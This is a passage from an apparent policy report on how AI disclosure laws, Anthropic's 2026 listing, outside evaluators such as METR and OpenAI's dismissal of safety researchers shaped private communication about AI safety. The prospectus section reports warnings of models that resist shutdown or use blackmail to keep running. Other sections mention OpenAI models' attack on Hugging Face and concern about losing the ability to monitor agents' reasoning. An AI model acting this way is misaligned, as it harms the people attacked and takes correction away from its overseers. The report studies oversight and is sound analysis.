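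Arnold and Llerena want wider reporting duties than the Forum does, but some of their suggestions would meet its objections. They would let a developer in the middle of an emergency send a short notice and explain the causes later, which would address the Forum's complaint that short deadlines produce unreliable reports. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that a company that looks hard for problems does not suffer for finding them.

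The Carnegie study by Singer and colleagues gives more weight to formal reports. It concludes that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and that officials must decide how to sort what they receive. The study recommends a "trust but verify" approach, which does not work if a company tells only officials it is on good terms with about an incident, because the state office then has nothing to check. On this view, informal briefings can add to the required reports but cannot replace them.

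### Lobbying filings and lists of meetings

Public registers record a little of this contact. In their federal filings, OpenAI and Anthropic reported much more lobbying in 2024 than in 2023:

| Company | Federal lobbying spending, 2023 | Federal lobbying spending, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.76 million |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 |

Most of this growth in developers' lobbying came while the 2023 federal order was in force and before any state had a law like SB 53 that made public disclosure compulsory. A further rise in 2026 might therefore only continue the trend. Lobbying filings would also omit most of the contacts that mattered in 2026, because an engineer showing a government tester how a model works does not count as lobbying.

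The European Commission's meeting lists come closer to a count of contacts, but the Commission extended the duty to publish meetings to all its managers only seven months before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. A simple comparison of developers' published meetings before and after 2025 would therefore show a rise even if the actual number of meetings had not changed. Researchers could avoid this by counting only meetings with the senior officials whom the duty covered throughout, but they would then leave out most of the staff who deal with AI developers day to day.

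British departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, usually with a few words on the subject. These lists could show whether developers met British ministers more often after California and the EU introduced their rules, though they could not separate the effect of the rules from that of AI's growing importance. They would not include the AI Security Institute's testing, which officials carry out rather than ministers.

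### Why private contact grew

Known contacts with American officials became more frequent and more serious in 2026. Several explanations are possible, and what prompted each contact helps to choose between them.

| Private contact | What prompted it | Did a disclosure rule require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the Commerce Department, 2023 to 2025 | The 2023 executive order | Yes |
| Testing by CAISI, from 2024 | Voluntary agreements | No |
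| Briefings on Mythos, spring 2026 | A model with strong hacking abilities | No |
| Talks about suspended models, June 2026 | A Commerce Department order | No |
| OpenAI's contact with authorities, July 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face | Not in California's view |
| Reports on cryptography, late 2026 | Discoveries by unreleased models | Apparently not |

The simplest explanation is that models became more capable and caused more trouble. Most of the contacts in 2026 followed a new model ability or an incident, and would probably have happened without SB 53. This explanation fits the timing better than any other.

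Private contact may also have grown despite the new disclosures, because they lacked the information officials needed. The NSA could not learn from a framework published in January whether a model released in April would break into a bank's computer systems. The three new testing agreements came four months after SB 53 took effect, so public documents did not make private testing unnecessary. They were unlikely to, since the largest developers had already been publishing frameworks voluntarily.

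The talks about legislation are the best evidence that disclosure laws caused some of the contact. Without the laws in California, New York and Illinois, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had less reason to ask Congress for a federal law to override state laws. But these talks are mostly about the rules, and an official could take part in dozens of them without learning anything about a particular model's risks.

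No one can measure how much each explanation contributed, because only about half a dozen companies matter and nearly all the rules cover the same ones, which leaves no comparison group. Meta is an unreliable comparison. It declined to sign the European Code and was not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May 2026, but it chose to stay out of both, so any difference in its private contacts could reflect its attitude to governments instead of the effect of a rule. New York's law will not help much when it takes effect in January 2027, because it will cover the same developers.

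California receives the reports that SB 53 requires, while most of the known private contact is with federal agencies that have no part in the law. During the same months, the federal government moved from a hands-off approach to reviewing models before release. A developer might have become more guarded with California and more open with federal agencies at the same time, for unrelated reasons.

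The sample also overrepresents crises, because outsiders hear about a private contact when a company announces it, a journalist uncovers it or an official mentions it at a hearing, all of which are more likely in a crisis. Routine calls go unrecorded, so if a developer's safety team used to phone an official every month about minor problems and stopped in January 2026 on a lawyer's advice, these records would not show the change.

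## AI developers, investors and outside evaluators

In 2026, AI developers spoke privately to investors and outside evaluators as well as to officials. Anthropic spent the second half of the year seeking investors for a share sale, and in October it gave six people from METR, an outside evaluator, desks in its offices. What a developer may tell investors depends on whether its shares trade publicly, while its contract with an evaluator mainly determines what it may share with that evaluator.

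### From private company to listed company

Suppose a developer expects its next model to cross a risk threshold in March, which will delay the launch by three months.

A private company can tell one fund about a delay without telling another, because it has no general duty to treat investors alike. Fraud law still forbids it to lie to either fund or to mislead one by omitting a material fact.

Once the company starts a public offering, it has to sell the shares through a prospectus, and buyers can sue if the prospectus misleads them. The safe harbour would not protect a forecast of the delay. A 2019 SEC rule still lets the company sound out large institutions in private meetings before the offering, although SEC staff may ask to see any written material it uses.

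After the listing, Regulation Fair Disclosure applies. If the delay is material and the company tells one fund about it, the company must also tell the public, unless the fund agrees to keep the information confidential.

Anthropic went through all three stages in less than six months.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who learned what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic sends the SEC a draft prospectus in confidence | The public learns only that the draft exists |
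| August | The finance chief, Krishna Rao, meets prospective investors | Chosen investors hear about products, customers and management |
| 14 October | Anthropic invites selected institutions to its headquarters | They can question senior managers |
| 26 October | Anthropic files the prospectus publicly | Everyone can read its 335 pages |
| 10 November | The roadshow begins | Investors in New York, Boston and San Francisco attend meetings |
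| 19 November | Trading begins | Regulation Fair Disclosure now covers Anthropic's private meetings |

Anthropic disclosed very little in its public notices. In June it announced the confidential draft in a few sentences and said it had not yet set a price or a number of shares (Anthropic, 2026). In November it gave the price range, the number of shares and the addresses of two banks that would supply a prospectus, but no information about its models (Anthropic, 2026).

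Unlike most confidential reports, the draft prospectus eventually becomes public. A company must publish the prospectus and every earlier draft at least 15 days before its roadshow, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), and Anthropic left exactly 15 days. The SEC also normally publishes its comments and the company's replies some weeks after it finishes its review. Anyone will then be able to check whether the SEC's questions changed what Anthropic wrote about safety. Nothing similar exists for the quarterly risk summaries that developers send to California.

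### What investors heard before the listing

Journalists have reported three rounds of private meetings but very little of what anyone said. Rao's August meetings covered the Claude models, the coding assistant, the corporate business, the management team and the company's record of developing products, but not specific financial results or a target valuation, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Holds Early Investor Meetings Ahead Of Potential IPO* (2026). The article does not list safety among the topics, though a short news item can easily leave one out.

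The Business Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before Thanksgiving holiday* (2026) gave the date and place of the October event. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Sends Investors IPO Invitations Ahead Of Potential Thanksgiving Debut* added that a select group would meet senior managers. Anthropic announced METR's new access the following day. It may have told its guests about the access first, but nobody has reported whether it did.

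At least one investor was unhappy with Anthropic's roadshow. Income Magazine's *Interes puternic al investitorilor pentru listarea Anthropic*, a Romanian summary of a Reuters report, reports the complaint that company representatives did not answer some questions in detail and that the banks' staff mostly kept to prepared statements. At one meeting, investors also could not ask questions by conference call, as they usually can. Lawyers' advice would explain this, since anything said at these meetings has to match the prospectus. But Anthropic also had little need to persuade investors, who by the third day had ordered six times as many shares as were on sale.

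Forecasts circulated anyway, with some banks projecting revenue of about $270 billion to $280 billion in 2028. Investors used that figure to value the company, though one who decided not to buy expected about 30% less. Companies often help banks with their projections before an offering, but it is unclear how much Anthropic did so. No comparable safety forecast from the meetings, such as a date for crossing the next risk threshold, has become public. The doubts investors described to Reuters were commercial. They questioned whether Anthropic could stay ahead of Google and whether Claude would sell as well to other office workers as it had to programmers.

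No notes, transcript or attendance list from any of these meetings appears to be public, so there is no evidence of whether investors heard anything about safety that the public did not.

### Safety in the prospectus

Anthropic devoted 93 pages of its prospectus to risks. SpaceX used 38, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Many of the risks Anthropic listed could apply to any company, such as losing key staff. But Anthropic also wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it, turn it into a weapon or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes passages about models that might "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to stay in operation. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic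 AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic gave the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomy can lead to.

Anthropic's most specific warnings about future capabilities concern AI that helps to build AI. Flaws could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", and new models could arrive too fast for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would recognise every capability it should restrict.

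Investors learn from these passages what could go wrong, but not how likely it is or when it might happen. The companies probably omit likelihood and timing because they fear lawsuits, which is also why other companies leave forecasts out of their prospectuses.

Readers disagreed about how frank the filing was. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said he thought the company had played down the danger. He said it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treated aligning its models as a routine problem.

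Anthropic's risk reports are easier for an outsider to test than a company's prospectus. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers what the reports contain, what the company may redact, and how it chooses external reviewers and gives them access. METR has taken part in several reviews, and the nonprofit SecureBio is checking the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. The SEC reviews the disclosures in a prospectus but doesn't test the company's models.

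The prospectus and the safety policy agree on how much freedom Anthropic keeps. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the older policy required certain safeguards at defined levels of capability and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in early 2026. It said the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable, while *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, called flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle. He reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

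An investor could once have used the published policy to guess when safety might delay a product. This is now harder, so a private conversation with Anthropic's managers would be more useful, but the managers have been less free to have one since 19 November.

### Alphabet, Microsoft and OpenAI

Regulation Fair Disclosure has covered Microsoft since 2000 and Google, now part of Alphabet, since it went public in 2004. OpenAI is still private. It has postponed its public offering, and Altman has argued that going public now would be ill-advised. The company is seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of nearly $1.4 trillion, and it can tell them things about its models that it tells nobody else.

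In principle, these companies could serve as a comparison group, because Anthropic's legal position changed in November 2026 and theirs did not. If Anthropic's private communication about safety fell relative to theirs, the listing would be a likely cause.

The rule on material information may restrict private conversation about safety more at a specialised AI company than at a conglomerate. A three-month delay to a Claude model could matter a great deal to Anthropic's shareholders. The same delay to one of Google's models might not be material to Alphabet, which earns much of its revenue from advertising, and an Alphabet executive could then legally mention it in a private meeting.

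Nobody seems to have published an account of what Alphabet or Microsoft tell investors privately about AI safety, or of what OpenAI tells investors in its funding rounds.

### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators see material that the public and most investors never see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to the company's safety work would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows it to evaluators and has them publish evidence and conclusions.

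Charnock and colleagues describe an earlier METR review in which Anthropic shared existing internal documents and answered written and spoken questions. David Rein of METR also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

The October arrangement goes much further. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, sets out the three levels of access that Anthropic is developing:

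| Level | What the evaluator sees | Whether it may publish | Known example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Yes, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may publicly challenge | None named |
| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Much as at the second level | METR |

Anthropic had wanted tighter terms. Reuters reported in the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that all developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. The access terms for Apollo Research, which also tests advanced models, do not appear to be public.

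Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners who work permanently inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank examiners have legal powers and keep most of their findings confidential, whereas METR can publish its findings and cannot compel Anthropic to act. Prescott's argument about candour implies that people will hold back from an examiner who publishes. Anthropic has tried to counter this by encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The six METR researchers are well placed to judge whether staff do so.

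Developers also choose who evaluates them. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its choice of external reviewers has needed approval from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors. This check is weaker if the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, as thezvi concludes from the prospectus.

The listing could complicate METR's work. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess. Holding no equity also helps keep METR outside the groups that Regulation Fair Disclosure covers, so Anthropic's staff can keep telling it material facts. But if METR publicly objects to a redaction, investors will want to know what Anthropic removed. If that information is material, an executive cannot explain it privately to a favoured fund.

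### The dismissals at OpenAI

Over the summer OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine internal records about its models' attack on Hugging Face. METR published a detailed report in late August, and on 12 September Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving evaluators more access. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

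Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

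OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. OpenAI has not said publicly what else they did, so outsiders cannot judge between the two accounts.

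On 8 October the three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. They feared that the company's internal and external statements about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, and OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations.

So far, the evidence of a chilling effect consists mostly of fears voiced by people in a dispute with their former employer. thezvi noted that OpenAI's remaining staff had not commented. A chilling effect would produce that silence, but employees at most companies would also say nothing publicly about a colleague's dismissal.

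This dispute exposes a gap in SB 53, although no disclosure law caused it. The law protects employees who report serious risks to the attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so an engineer who talks to METR has to rely on the employer's own policy. Korbak complains that nobody told him what he had done wrong. Anthropic published its terms a week later, so its staff can at least read which subjects are off limits.

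### California starts to regulate auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws that begin to regulate this kind of access as a profession. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

California's AB 1405 will require anyone who audits AI companies' compliance with state law to register from 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). SB 813 creates a voluntary higher status, the "independent verification organization", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Nine days later, Newsom signed an order that brought much of the preparation forward to 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

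Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. The incentive is legal protection, since under SB 813 an audit is relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI model. The software industry group BSA welcomed late amendments that removed a proposed state commission and plans for the state to write safety standards.

Developers may pay for their own audits, but a verification organisation's fee cannot depend on the result. Registered auditors may not assess their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during an audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have stopped them from joining the client for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that rule.

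The audit report goes to the developer. AB 1405 requires the report to describe any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, but does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. A verification organisation must report to the state every year on its methods and funding, but this report need not include its findings about any company. The public could therefore learn less from formal access under California law than from METR's contract with Anthropic. In his order, Newsom also asked for advice on placing verifiers inside AI companies, which would make the two arrangements more similar.

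In an article on Mondaq, a law firm advises investors to ask whether a company has had an audit, and to follow up if it has not or if problems remain. If investors take this advice, a formal audit system will lead to more private questions.

### Which outcomes fit

The growth in evaluators' access fits complementarity best. It happened while SB 53 was in force, and part of METR's and SecureBio's work is to check risk reports that Anthropic publishes. But Anthropic attributes the change to more powerful models and to promises it made in September, not to any disclosure law. The OpenAI dismissals would fit chilling if the researchers are right about their former colleagues, but the cause would be an employer's decision, not a duty to publish. The record of investor meetings fits any of the four outcomes, because nobody outside the meetings knows what investors have heard about safety before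 or since the listing.

METR may have the most useful data. It could count how many questions each developer's staff answered every month, how many they declined, and how much each company redacted. If OpenAI's staff answered fewer questions after October while staff at other developers answered about as many as before, that would give the researchers' fear some support. Anthropic would be a poor comparison, because its staff were newly encouraged to talk in the same month.

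A researcher would need dated notes of investors' meetings with Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet and Microsoft, starting well before January 2026, to separate the effect of SB 53 on those conversations from the effect of Anthropic's listing. An asset manager that invests in all four could supply the notes, as Standard Life did for British companies. The space that analysts' reports on Anthropic give to safety will be a cruder measure, but available sooner. Analysts at the banks that sold its shares can publish their first reports in mid-December, after the usual 25-day wait.
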